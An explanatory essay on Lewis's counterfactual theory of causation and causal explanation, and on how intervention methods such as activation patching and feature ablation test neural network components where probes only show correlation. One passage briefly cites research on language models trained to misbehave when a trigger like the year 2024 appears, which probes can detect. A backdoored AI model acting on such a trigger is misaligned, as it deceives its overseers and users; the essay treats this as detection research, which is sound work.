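# Causal explanation by intervention: Lewis, Hacking and the testing of neural network components

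## Why observing a system is not enough to explain it

Explaining a system by intervention means changing one part of it and seeing what else changes. Philosophers have argued since at least the 1940s about what such a change shows. Since about 2017, researchers have applied the same reasoning to neural networks to find out which parts are responsible for the outputs. Intervening takes more work than observing, but it is worthwhile because the same observations usually fit several different accounts of what causes what.

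The stock example is a barometer. Its needle falls some hours before a storm arrives, so anyone who kept a log of both could forecast storms from the needle fairly well. But pushing the needle down with a finger brings no storm. Falling air pressure causes both the needle's fall and the storm, so the needle's fall is only a correlate of the storm (something that varies along with it).

The log alone does not separate these. One common measure of how closely two things go together is mutual information, which Cameron Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, defines as

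$$I(X,Y) = H(X) - H(X|Y),$$

where $H(X)$, the entropy of $X$, is the average surprise in learning its value, and $H(X|Y)$ is the surprise that remains once $Y$ is known. The measure is symmetric. The needle carries exactly as much information about the storm as the storm carries about the needle, whereas causation normally runs one way. Nor does it help to add that causes come first, because the needle does fall first. The philosopher David Lewis (1973), in *Causation*, made this point about side effects in general: a side effect of some cause can easily precede the cause's other effects without producing them.

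Someone who also recorded the pressure could notice that, among days with the same pressure, the position of the barometer's needle does not improve the forecast. But that person would already have to suspect the pressure. A more direct test is to move the needle and wait. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an experimenter who sets the dial with a randomising device; if the needle's position then no longer correlates with the weather, it was never a cause of storms. Randomising matters because an experimenter who set the dial to match the pressure would preserve the old correlation and learn nothing.

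It also matters whether a causal claim is about one case or about cases in general. "Tuesday's fall in pressure caused Tuesday's storm" is about one case, while "Falls in pressure cause storms" is general. Lewis confined his own theory to single cases and pointed out that a general sentence like this can mean at least three things: that some fall has caused some storm, that every storm has a fall among its causes, or that every fall causes a storm. The second could easily be true and the third false, since many falls in pressure pass without a storm. It is easy to confuse single and general claims in research on neural networks too. An experiment on a single input can support the claim that one part of the network caused one output. Showing that the network uses that part for a whole kind of task requires testing many inputs and checking which of the three readings the evidence supports.

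### The parts of a language model

A language model takes a stretch of text and scores every possible next token, which is a word or a fragment of a word. The model first turns each token of the input into a vector, a list that may contain several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to them. Researchers call the running vector at each position in the text the residual stream.

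In the transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer makes two additions. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write them as follows, leaving out a rescaling step:

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$. The first addition comes from the attention heads, several of which work in parallel in each layer. A head carries information from one position in the text to another. For each position, it computes weights over the positions available to it and adds in a weighted mixture of their contents. The second addition comes from a small network called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear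 function to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original size. The entries of the intermediate vector are neurons, though some authors use the word for any coordinate of any vector in the network. The number or vector that a part produces on a given input is its activation.

Since every step is an addition, the residual stream at any layer is just the original token vector plus everything that the heads and MLPs have added so far:

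$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k)\right).$$

After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the model gives it of coming next. Given the text "The capital of France is", a competent model gives "Paris" a much higher logit than "Rome".

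Every value in this process is computed by known arithmetic from the input and the network's stored weights. An experimenter who has the weights can read any of these values. She can also overwrite one, run the rest of the computation, and compare the result with an unmodified run on the same input. This comparison shows what would have happened otherwise, which for a storm has to be inferred. Activation patching, which takes the new value from a run on a different input, depends on this ability to overwrite values and rerun the network. Biologists cannot do the same with a brain, because their electrodes reach only a small fraction of its cells and they cannot repeat the same moment in an animal's life.

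Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, grant that a network's graph of computations is already its full causal graph, from input to output. Researchers still have to look for causes inside the network because that graph is too large for a person to understand. Mueller and colleagues describe the 1986 paper by Rumelhart and colleagues that popularised backpropagation, the standard way of training networks, as arguably the first study of this kind. Rumelhart and colleagues inspected every weight and activation in their network and worked out what rule each neuron encoded, which nobody can do with billions of weights. A printout of every multiplication behind one answer would be complete and correct, but almost useless to a person who wanted to know why the model gave it. When a model refuses a request, for example, Mueller and colleagues ask whether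 an internal concept of toxicity led to the refusal, or only some superficial sign of it, such as the mention of a demographic group. These two causes could lead the model to treat the next request differently. The full computation contains the answer, but nobody can find it there by reading. Researchers therefore want a much smaller causal graph that keeps the parts that matter, in a form a person can understand.

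It is not obvious what those parts should be. Heads and neurons are the natural candidates because they are built into the architecture, but Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that they often don't correspond to any clear role. Many neurons respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts. Researchers have therefore turned to features, which are often directions in the space of activations that they take to represent some property of the input. Williams and colleagues doubt that there is one true way to divide a network. They think the best division depends on what the researcher is trying to do, just as biologists study ecosystems, organs and molecules without treating any one of these levels as the real one. If they are right, the causes that a study reports will depend partly on which units the researchers chose to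 test.

### Information that a network holds but does not use

Probing is a popular way to study a network without intervening on it. A probe is a separate, usually simple, classifier. Researchers run many inputs through the network, record the activations at some layer, and train the probe to predict a property of the input from them, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense or whether a statement is true. If the probe does well on new inputs, the activations carry information about that property. This doesn't show that the network uses the information, just as a barometer's reading can predict a storm without causing it.

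Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested the inference directly. They trained small language networks (older designs than the transformer) to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some of the networks only on sentence pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. Then they probed for tense, using other sentences with varied tenses. For one network design, the probe identified the tense correctly 82.8% of the time, where guessing would have given 50%. The figure for a network trained on mixed tenses was 82.9%.

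Much of the information came from the ready-made word vectors the networks started with. When the researchers used random starting vectors instead, the probe's accuracy on that design fell to about 63%, which was still above chance and about the same whether or not tense varied in training. In a further experiment, the task depended only on the first letters of two strings, and Ravichander and colleagues inserted an irrelevant letter into half of the strings at random. A probe could detect that letter well above chance. Networks with more room in their vectors kept more of this irrelevant information, so there is little reason to expect the problem to disappear in larger models.

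Yetman gives the example of a printed map of Toronto, which carries information about the city's streets and also about the ink the factory had in stock when it printed the map. A walker who finds her way by the map uses only the information about the streets, although a chemist could recover the information about the ink from the paper. On this view, a state that carries information about something also represents that thing if the system can use the information to behave reliably with respect to it, and if the state helps produce that behaviour. To find out whether the state helps produce the behaviour, one generally has to alter the state.

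A powerful probe might also learn the task itself by picking up on accidental patterns. Barez and colleagues describe Hewitt and Liang's standard safeguard, in which researchers train a second probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from that of the first. This is a sensible precaution, but it addresses only whether the information is present, not whether the network uses it.

Evidence from current language models supports the same conclusion. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports trials in which a model had to pick the correct value from among competing ones and picked a wrong one. A probe on the final layer recovered the correct value on about 74% of those trials, compared with about 2% by chance. The paper concludes that the information was present but not used. That may be a little strong, because the model could have used the information weakly while something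 else outweighed it, and a probe cannot distinguish between these two cases. In either case, the information was present but did not determine the answer.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, went further by intervening. They studied a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google model with about nine billion weights, when the model was instructed to respond incorrectly to factual statements. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the model's activations at one layer into features drawn from a set of 16,384. They ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe, and then by how strongly small changes to each affected the gap between the logits for "True" and "False". Only twelve features were in the top hundred of both rankings.

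The team then removed sets of features and counted how often the model's answer flipped between "True" and "False". Removing features that were high on both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of answers, depending on how many the team removed. Removing features that were high only on the probe's list flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. However, removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's own reading about five times as much as removing the shared ones. The probe-only features are much like the parts of a barometer, because interfering with them changes the reading but has little effect on the weather.

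The probe-only features are probably better described as weak causes than as no causes at all. Their figure of 6% is well above the 1% for random features, and their contrast with the shared features was weaker when Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on one half of the statements and removed them on the other half (12% for the shared features, 8.5% for the probe-only ones, 1% for random ones). Still, the experiment establishes that nobody could have found the difference between the shared and probe-only features from the probe alone.

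Probes can still be useful, just as barometers are. Barez and colleagues cite work by MacDiarmid and colleagues on models trained to misbehave when a trigger, such as the year 2024, appeared in the input. Simple probes separated triggered inputs from ordinary ones almost perfectly. A reliable correlate is enough for someone who only wants a warning, but not for someone who wants to know what produces the behaviour or how to stop it.

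### Who answers which question

Four thinkers supply most of the philosophy behind this kind of experiment, and their ideas are easily confused. Lewis asked what causation is and what it is to explain an event. In 1973 he proposed that one event causes another if a chain of events leads from the first to the second and each would not have occurred without the one before. Ian Hacking, a philosopher of science, asked when anyone may believe in things that nobody can observe, such as electrons. His chapter *Experimentation and scientific realism* (2012), first published in 1983, argues that the best evidence comes from using such things to produce new effects, as "tools, instruments not for thinking but for doing". Maja Sidzińska's *A Pragmatist Interpretation and Defense of Entity Realism* reads him as treating such use as sufficient but not necessary, so things that nobody can use this way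 may also be real. Unlike Lewis and Hacking, the philosopher James Woodward and the computer scientist Judea Pearl tie causation itself to intervention. Roughly, X causes Y if some suitable change to X, made from outside, would change Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that no human being has to make the change.

Neither Lewis nor Hacking defined causation as manipulation. Lewis's definition doesn't require anyone to act, and his paper mentions control only as one example of dependence, alongside measurement and perception. Hacking assumed that electrons have causal powers and asked what using those powers entitles an experimenter to believe. The literature on neural networks can obscure this. Mueller and colleagues cite Lewis's 1973 paper for the phrase "counterfactual interventions", although Lewis is the source only for the counterfactuals, and the notion of intervention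 comes from the tradition of Woodward and Pearl.

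## Lewis's theory: an effect depends on its cause

Lewis opened his 1973 paper with a passage in which David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, defined causation twice. Hume first defined a cause as an object followed by another, where every object like the first is followed by one like the second. He then added, as if rephrasing this, "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". Lewis pointed out that this is a different proposal. On the first definition, striking a match caused a flame partly because flames follow all strikings of that kind. The second concerns only this match and whether there would have been a flame if nobody had struck it. A statement about what would have happened if something had been different is called a counterfactual.

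Most philosophers after Hume developed his first definition. In the version Lewis argued against, a cause is any member of a minimal set of actual conditions that together suffice for the effect, given the laws of nature. "Minimal" means the set would not suffice if any member were missing. Suppose that a short circuit, the oxygen in the room and the lack of a sprinkler are together enough to burn a house down. The short circuit counts as a cause because the oxygen and the lack of a sprinkler would not have been enough without it.

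Lewis objected that things other than causes can pass this test. An effect can pass as a cause of its own cause. If only a short circuit could have started this fire, then the fire, together with facts about the house, guarantees that there was a short circuit. A backup that never got to act can also pass, if it would have been enough to produce the effect. A side effect can pass too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (2021) gives an example that J. L. Mackie, who developed the best-known modern regularity theory, raised against his own theory. Factory hooters sound in Manchester at five o'clock, and a moment later workers in London go home. If the hooters could only have sounded because it was five, their sounding guarantees that it is five, which in turn guarantees, given the arrangements in London, that the workers there go home.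 The test therefore counts the Manchester hooters as a cause of the Londoners going home.

Lewis admitted that he had no proof that the regularity theory was beyond repair, but he thought its prospects were dark and that it was time to try something else. Its prospects now look somewhat better than he expected. Graßhoff and May, and later Baumgartner, strike out any condition that is redundant once the others are on the list. This removes the hooters, because its being five o'clock already covers every case in which they would matter. The repair requires each effect to have at least two alternative causes. It may also have a deeper problem, since according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Andreas and Günther showed in 2024 that Baumgartner's theory can define causation in non-causal terms or handle the standard test cases, but not both.

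### Comparing possible worlds

Lawyers had long relied on something like Hume's second definition. Under their "but-for" test, a driver's speeding caused an injury if the injury would not have happened but for the speeding. In *The genesis of Lewis's counterfactual analysis of causation*, Beebee (2022) finds no sign that Lewis knew of this test when he first proposed a counterfactual analysis in a 1958 term paper, aged about seventeen. Philosophers had mostly avoided such analyses because counterfactuals seemed at least as obscure as causation.

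Nelson Goodman had shown in 1947 how hard it is to say when a counterfactual is true. If nobody strikes a dry match, it seems true that it would have lit if someone had. To show this, one can combine the striking with other facts, such as the dryness of the match, and derive the flame from the laws of nature. But the match did not light, and someone who keeps that fact and gives up the dryness can derive instead that the match would have been damp if struck. Goodman needed a rule about which facts to keep, and the only one he could find was to keep those that would still have held if someone had struck the match. That rule relies on another counterfactual, so it cannot explain when counterfactuals are true.

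Lewis's solution was to compare possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might have been. He believed that these other worlds are as real as ours, but most philosophers who use the idea do not. Some worlds resemble ours more than others do, and Lewis called these closer. He wrote "if A were true, C would be true" as

$$A \mathbin{\Box\!\!\rightarrow} C,$$

and counted it as true in either of two cases: A is true at no possible world, or some world where A and C are both true is closer to ours than any world where A is true and C is false. In the cases that matter, this means that it takes less of a departure from actuality to have A with C than to have A without C.

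Any two worlds must be comparable in closeness to ours, though they may tie, and no other world may be as close to ours as ours is to itself. So if A and C are both true in our world, the counterfactual is true, because our world is the closest one where A holds. If the closest world with both A and C ties with a world that has A without C, the counterfactual is false.

The match is no longer a problem. Beebee explains that a world where someone strikes it and it lights needs only one break with the actual laws, to get it struck. Making it damp as well takes a second break, so a world where someone strikes it while it is damp is further from the actual world.

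### From dependence to causation

Lewis next defined causal dependence between events. Write $O(c)$ for the proposition that event $c$ occurs. Event $e$ depends causally on event $c$ if two counterfactuals are true:

$$O(c) \mathbin{\Box\!\!\rightarrow} O(e) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \neg O(c) \mathbin{\Box\!\!\rightarrow} \neg O(e).$$

When $c$ and $e$ both happened, the first conditional is automatically true, so we only need to check the second, that $e$ would not have occurred without $c$. This is Hume's second definition of a cause.

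The events must be distinct, so neither can be part of the other or imply it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives the example of writing the name "Larry". Nobody could have written it without writing "rr", but writing "rr" is part of writing the name, not a cause of it. Lewis also meant particular events, not whatever fits a description. If Socrates had fled and been eaten by a lion, he would still have died, but his death would have been a different event.

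Lewis held that dependence is enough for causation. He did not think causation requires dependence, because he took causation to be transitive, meaning that if $c$ causes $d$ and $d$ causes $e$, then $c$ causes $e$. Dependence is not always transitive. Even if $d$ would not have occurred without $c$, and $e$ would not have occurred without $d$, something else might have brought about $e$ in the absence of $c$. Lewis therefore defined a causal chain as a finite sequence of actual events in which each depends on the one before, and said that one event causes another if such a chain leads from the first to the second.

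On this theory, an event has a great many causes. In a letter of 1961 that Beebee quotes, Lewis wrote that his grandfather's birth had caused his correspondent to receive the letter. He admitted that he balked at saying such things, but found them easier to accept when he thought through each link in turn. Later he appealed to historians, who trace a chain of events and conclude that the last was an effect of the first. Philosophers have since offered apparent counterexamples to transitivity, but Lewis never gave it up. He also did not try to say which of an event's causes deserves to be called "the" cause. He thought people choose that one for all sorts of reasons, such as its being unusual or blameworthy, and he wanted to explain what it takes to be a cause at all.

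The 1973 theory assumes deterministic laws, under which two worlds that match perfectly up to some time cannot differ later unless something breaks the laws. In 1986 Lewis extended the theory to chance events by requiring only that the effect's chance would have been much lower without the cause. If someone raises the chance that a bomb will explode, and it does explode, they can count as a cause of the explosion even though it might have happened anyway.

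### Why the pressure does not depend on the barometer

If a barometer works properly, then for each pressure the air might have had, there is a reading the barometer would have shown. The reading therefore depends on the pressure. Lewis thought it sounded better to say that if the reading had been higher, the barometer would have been wrong than to say that the pressure would have been higher. Spoiling the barometer is a smaller departure from actuality than changing the weather, because a barometer is more localised and more delicate. The laws alone do not make the dependence run only from pressure to reading, because they support inferences both ways.

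Lewis treated the needle and the storm in the same way. In his view, if the needle had not fallen, the pressure would still have fallen just as it did, and the needle would somehow have failed to respond. The storm would have come anyway, so it does not depend on the needle. Someone might argue that it does, because without the needle's fall the pressure would not have fallen and there would have been no storm, but Lewis denied that the pressure would have been any different.

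A rule that causes must come before their effects would not help here, because the needle falls first. The rule would also exclude backward causation by definition, although some serious physical hypotheses involve it. It would also trivialise any attempt to define the direction of time by the direction of causation.

Lewis's own solution also has a drawback, because it requires a violation of the laws of nature. Under deterministic laws, a working barometer must respond to a fall in pressure. If it doesn't respond in some possible world with the same past, that world breaks the laws of the actual world at that point, since no world breaks its own laws. Lewis accepted this and called the violation a small miracle. The past before the miracle is the actual past, and events after it follow the actual laws again. Overwriting one activation in a neural network and letting the rest of the computation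 run has much the same structure.

Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, admitted that people sometimes reason from a changed present to a changed past, which he called backtracking. In an example he borrowed, Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday and Jack is still furious. If Jim asked Jack for help today, it seems Jack would refuse. But Jim is proud and would never ask after such a quarrel, so if he did ask, the quarrel must not have happened, and Jack would help. Lewis thought both lines of reasoning could be right, though not in the same conversation, because counterfactuals are vague and context settles how to read them. On the usual reading, the quarrel still happened and Jim somehow overcame his pride. Lewis's theory of causation uses only this non-backtracking reading.

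Lewis considered writing the fixed past into the definition, but he wanted it to follow from the way worlds are ordered. Such a definition would keep actual history until shortly before the event, make the change, and then let the actual laws take over. History can't be kept right up to the event because a match that lay a foot from the box could not have struck it at noon without moving earlier. Lewis agreed that this method works well in ordinary cases. But he could not see how to apply it to "if kangaroos had no tails", which is not about any particular time, and he did not want a definition to settle whether time travel is possible.

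### Nixon and the button

Several critics, including Kit Fine, had argued that closeness gives the wrong answers. In Fine's example, it seems true, or at least we can imagine it to be true, that if President Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust. But a world where he presses it and some small fault stops the missiles is surely much more like ours than a world in ruins. Lewis's rule then seems to make the counterfactual false.

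Lewis replied by comparing several worlds where Nixon presses the button. He assumed that the actual laws are deterministic, that the button works, and that Nixon never in fact pressed it.

| What happens | Breaches of the actual laws | Exact match with actual history |
|---|---|---|
| A few extra neurons fire in Nixon's brain, he presses the button, and the missiles fly | One small one | Until just before he presses it |
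| Nixon presses the button with no breach of law | None | At no time, past or future |
| Extra neurons fire, Nixon presses the button, and the signal vanishes in the wire | Two small ones | Until just before he presses it |
| Extra neurons fire, Nixon presses the button, and then the signal and every trace of the act vanish | A small one, then a huge and varied one | Always, except for a short time around the act |

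The world where the missiles fly must come out closest if Fine's counterfactual is to be true. The world where the signal vanishes looks very like ours, but it does not match ours exactly. Nixon's fingerprints are on the button, the wire is slightly warmer, and a tape has recorded the click. To remove all this takes many different violations of law in many places. Lewis concluded that the standard reading of counterfactuals ranks similarities in this order:

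1. It is most important to avoid large, widespread and varied violations of law.
2. Next comes making the region of exact match with actual history as large as possible.
3. After that comes avoiding even small, local violations of law.
4. Approximate similarity in particular facts matters little or not at all, even when we care about those facts very much.

The world with the complete cover-up is less similar to ours on the first point. The world without a miracle is less similar on the second, since under deterministic laws it differs from ours at every moment of the past. The world where the signal vanishes requires an extra small miracle, which produces only an approximate match.

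None of these rules mentions the past. Lewis explained the fixed past by the fact that, in worlds like ours, events leave many traces. A small miracle is enough to make a world diverge from our history, but he thought a miracle that made a different history rejoin ours would have to create or erase every trace separately. In Lewis's terms, later events heavily overdetermine earlier ones, because many separate sets of traces would each be enough, given the laws, to settle what had happened. Earlier events seldom overdetermine later ones nearly as much.

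### Early preemption

The ordering also supports Lewis's solution to the problem of preemption, which had troubled him for more than a decade. In preemption, one cause produces an effect that a backup would otherwise have produced. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, two assassins take aim at a dictator. The first shoots and kills him. The second sees her shoot and holds his fire, but would have shot if she had not. Her taking aim is clearly a cause of the death, but the death does not depend on it, because without her the second assassin would have killed the dictator.

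Lewis's solution was to look for an event between the cause and the effect, such as the first assassin's bullet halfway to its target. The bullet would not have been there if she had not taken aim, so it depends on her aiming. By then the second assassin has already held his fire, so if the bullet had not been there, nobody's shot would have killed the dictator. The death therefore depends on the bullet. These two steps form a chain from her aiming to the death, and no such chain connects his aiming to it. The intermediate event must come after the second assassin has held his fire, because before then he could still have stepped in.

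According to Lewis, if the bullet had not been in mid-air, the first assassin would still have fired and the second would still have held back, but her shot would somehow have failed to put a bullet there. An obvious objection is that without the bullet, she would not have fired, and then he would have. Lewis rejected this as another case of backtracking. The solution therefore needs both chains and small miracles.

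Beebee shows that Lewis took years to reach this view. In 1961 he considered a patient who takes two drugs, the first of which deactivates the second, and then recovers. He thought one could legitimately either affirm or deny that the first drug caused the recovery. As late as May 1971 he still identified causation with simple dependence, at least where the cause comes first, and he thought of using chains only in late 1972 or early 1973. Lewis's paper introduces chains as a consequence of transitivity, but he seems to have separated causation from dependence in order to solve the problem of preemption.

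This example is a case of early preemption, because the backup stops before the main process has finished. Chains do not help when the backup keeps going until the effect occurs (late preemption), and this was one of the problems that led Lewis to his later theory of influence. He also left aside symmetrical overdetermination, in which two causes act together and each would have been enough alone. Jerome Shaffer, the teacher who marked his first paper, had put such a case to him in 1958, in which a book rests on a table while a rope from the ceiling also holds it up. Either one alone would keep the book where it is. Lewis wrote in a footnote that such cases were useless as tests because "I lack firm naive opinions about them". That is a fair reason for not testing a definition on them, but his definition still implies that neither the table nor the rope is a cause if no chain runs through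 an event in between. Bernstein, in *David Lewis' Theories of Causation and their Influence*, considers it unacceptable to leave an effect without any causes. Courts had to decide such cases, and American law came to ask instead whether a person's negligence was a "substantial factor" in the harm.

### Objections to the ordering

One worry about the reply to Fine is that Lewis chose the ranking to get the answers he wanted. He openly said that we have to use the counterfactuals we already accept to work out which kind of similarity matters, not the other way round. The ranking can still be tested, because it also has to give the right answers in cases he did not use to construct it. The results were mixed. Lewis reported that cases from Tichý and Jackson seemed to require approximate similarity to count for nothing, while a case from Sidney Morgenbesser seemed to require it to count for something,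 and he said he would like to know why the cases differed.

Other critics object to the miracles. *Counterfactuals and temporal direction* considers banning them from the closest worlds whenever the supposition is possible under the actual laws. This would also answer the Nixon objection, since no miracle could then stop the signal. But under determinism, a world where he presses the button and nothing breaks the laws must differ from ours throughout the past. Lewis found it absurd that the whole of history would have been different if the present were even slightly different. The ban would also make most counterfactuals useless in practice, because nobody knows enough to say what such a past would contain. Bernstein cites some recent philosophers who defend backtracking readings, including Joyce and Khoo. Lewis could accept many of their examples, since he had allowed such readings in some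 contexts and needed only to exclude them from judgements about causes.

The most damaging objection is to the claim that rejoining our history takes a large miracle. Elga, in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence*, argues that a small one is often enough. Gretta cracks an egg into a hot pan at 8:00, and by 8:05 it has cooked. If we start from the exact state of the world at 8:05 and run the laws backwards, the egg uncooks, comes together and jumps into its shell. This requires extremely precise coordination among the molecules of the pan and the air. If we first shift a few molecules in the pan at 8:05, they disturb their neighbours as the laws run backwards, the disturbance spreads, and the egg never leaves the pan. The result is a past in which Gretta did not crack the egg, connected by one small miracle to a future that matches ours exactly from 8:05 onwards.

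The traces do not prevent this. In this world, the empty shell in the bin and Gretta's memory of cracking the egg both came about through an extremely unlikely series of coincidences, none of which broke a law. Lewis had assumed that such traces, together with the laws, guarantee that the event took place, but Elga points out that they only make it overwhelmingly probable. He argues that the same is true of many everyday processes that never run in reverse, such as milk mixing into coffee or a glass shattering.

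If this world is as close to the actual world as the one where a small miracle stops Gretta just before 8:00, it is no longer true that she would have gone without the egg if she had not cracked it. By Lewis's definition, her breakfast would then not depend on her cracking the egg, which is plainly wrong. Lewis ended his 1979 paper by regretting that he could not connect his asymmetries with the asymmetry of entropy, and that missing connection causes the problem here. Several later philosophers have tried to supply it by appealing to statistical mechanics, human agency, or both.

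One could also return to the recipe that Lewis rejected and stipulate that the past stays fixed. That is probably good enough for finding what caused a particular storm or fire, but it abandons his attempt to explain why causes normally come before their effects. Bernstein regards Lewis's counterfactuals as clear forerunners of the causal models that Pearl and others developed. Like fixing the past, these models are a shortcut. Their users write down directly which variables depend on which, so they can work out what a change would do without comparing whole worlds.

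## Lewis on explanation, and his later theory of influence

On Lewis's theory, almost every event has far more causes than anyone could list, but a person who asks why something happened wants an answer short enough to use. In *Causal Explanation* (1986), Lewis proposed that "to explain an event is to provide some information about its causal history", and he thought even a little information counts. The causal history contains the event itself, everything the event depends on, everything those things depend on, and so on back. Lewis meant the proposal to work with any account of causation, not only his own.

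### The causes of a car crash

Lewis's example is a car crash. The road was icy, a tyre was bald, the driver was drunk, and another car was approaching round a blind corner. If any one of these had been absent, the crash would not have happened, or would at least have been much less likely. Each of them has its own causes, so the history branches backwards like a tree, although some branches meet again. For example, the childhood that made the driver reckless is a cause of both the drinking and the bald tyre. Many steps also connect these causes to the crash. The corner and the oncoming car caused a swerve, the tyre and the ice turned the swerve into a skid, and the drunk driver then braked, which made things worse.

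As in 1973, Lewis thought that people who name "the" cause of an event pick out whichever part of its causal history matters for their purpose. If one person blames a crash on the tyre, another on the drink, and a third on the driver's bad upbringing, they may still agree about the history, which includes all three.

Lewis also denied that there is one right way to divide a causal history into causes. For example, the baldness of the tyre can be divided into the baldness of its inner half and of its outer half, and the driver's drunkenness into several impairments that may have contributed to the crash in different ways. Some divisions may be more natural than others. Williams and colleagues take a similar view of how to divide a neural network into parts.

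### How little an explanation can contain

Nobody could state the whole causal history of an event, so every explanation is partial. The simplest kind names a cause or traces a chain of causes. But Lewis pointed out that someone who cannot name any particular cause may still know what sort of process was at work. An engineer might know that a machine shook because of poorly damped feedback without knowing which part was supposed to do the damping. Explanatory information can also be negative. If someone asks why a CIA agent was there when a foreign dignitary dropped dead, and the true answer is "coincidence", that answer is informative because it rules out a plot.

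Lewis defended a stock example of an empty explanation. A patient takes opium and falls asleep, and the doctor explains that opium has a "dormitive virtue", meaning a power to cause sleep. Lewis agreed that this is not very informative, but it does rule out, for example, that opium is inert and its sellers secretly give each patient a real sleeping drug. If the doctor is right, something about the opium itself sent the patient to sleep. By the same standard, someone who learns that a particular layer of a network was responsible for an answer has learned something about why the model gave it, even if nobody knows what the layer does.

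Skow, in *Causal explanation*, states the test more exactly. A complete hypothesis about an event's causes lists them and adds that there were no others. A statement gives information about the causes if it rules out at least one complete hypothesis. Skow worries that this test is too easy to pass. If someone breaks a window with a bat, "the window broke because there are no ghosts" passes, since it rules out every hypothesis on which a ghost helped. One could reply that the statement is true but pointless, because everyone already knows there are no ghosts. Skow answers with a radium atom that decays without any cause. "It decayed because nothing caused it to" could be news to the listener, yet it sounds more like a denial that there is an explanation. Lewis could say that the decay did have causes, because without whatever formed the atom there would have been no chance of this decay. The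 ghost example is harder to dismiss, since it is not obvious that people who reject that explanation are merely mistaking a pointless statement for a false one.

Lewis's main opponent was Carl Hempel, who held that a proper explanation is a valid argument from laws of nature and particular facts to the conclusion that the event took place. Hempel compared a bare statement of a cause to a note saying that treasure is hidden somewhere, useful but not itself treasure. Lewis replied that the treasure is more like shipwrecked coins scattered across the seabed. Nobody will find them all, but each coin is worth having and may help to locate others. He added that our ancestors knew a great deal about what caused what, even if they hardly ever got the laws exactly right.

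Lewis also rejected the idea that a good explanation should make an event look likely, simple or familiar. If the event was a fluke, a good explanation should not hide this. An explanation can be bad because it is false, contains too little information, is a lucky guess, or covers a part of the event's causal history that doesn't interest the listener. Lewis pointed out that information on other subjects, such as Melbourne's trams, can have the same faults.

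### Why this rather than that

People who ask why an event happened can show which part of its causal history they want by naming an alternative. Lewis asked why he had visited Melbourne in 1979 rather than Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington. He went there because Monash University, in Melbourne, had invited him. He also went because he liked places with good friends, good philosophy and plenty of trains, but that would be the wrong answer to his question, since it would equally have been among the causes of a visit to Oxford. The answer to a contrastive question has to cite something in the actual causal history that would have been missing from the history of the alternative.

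The question does not have to state the alternative. If someone asks why Lewis *flew* to Brisbane, his reasons for going there do not answer the question, because he would have had the same reasons if he had taken the train. He flew because he had too little time to go by train. Researchers similarly choose a contrast when they pick the second input for activation patching.

This distinction also helps us understand explanations of chance events. A radon-222 atom has a 50% chance of decaying within about 3.8 days. If it decays in that time, we can explain the decay by describing its causal history. But we can't explain why it decayed rather than survived, because the same history could have led to either outcome. Lewis concluded that people are right to explain chance events and also right to call them inexplicable, because they are answering different questions.

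### Explanations that do not seem causal

Some explanations of events don't appear to mention causes. Lewis discussed a beam of light that travels from A to B through uneven glass and passes through C on the way. One explanation is that C is on the quickest path from A to B, and light always takes the quickest path. But being on that path does not cause the light to pass through C. Lewis doubted that this explains why the light reached C. If it does, he thought, it is because the listener already knows that the glass at each point bends the light there, and can therefore infer something about the pattern of glass that steered the beam.

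Lewis gave a different reply about a collapsing star that stops because physics allows no denser state. The explanation is that nothing caused the star to stop, apart from whatever caused it to collapse. He considered this to be information about the causal history, just as "there aren't any" is information about arctic penguins. His third case was Walt, who is immune to smallpox because he has antibodies. The antibodies do not cause his immunity, because his immunity consists of having them. Lewis agreed that this explains the fact that something or other protects Walt, but that fact is not an event.

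Skow describes a newer example, which the philosopher Marc Lange has used. Smith tries to share 23 strawberries equally among three children and fails, because 23 is not divisible by three. Her failure is an event, so Lewis could not answer as he did about Walt. He could say that the arithmetic rules out some hypotheses about the causes, such as the hypothesis that she would have succeeded if she had counted more carefully. That may be enough under his standard, but only because the standard is so low that it is hard to think of any true and relevant statement that would fail to meet it.

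### Billy's rock and the Sergeant's order

Lewis's account of explanation has lasted better than his 1973 account of causation, which could not handle late preemption, where a backup process keeps going until the effect occurs. *Causation as Influence* (Lewis 2004), the full version of a paper from 2000, uses the example of Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters the bottle, and Billy's flies through the space where it stood. Suzy's throw, not Billy's, caused the shattering. But the shattering does not depend on her throw, because without it his rock would have broken the bottle a moment later.

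As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, an intermediate event does not create a chain of dependence from Suzy's throw to the shattering. Suzy's rock would not have been in mid-air if she had not thrown it. But the shattering does not depend on her rock being there, because if it had vanished in mid-air, Billy's rock would still have broken the bottle.

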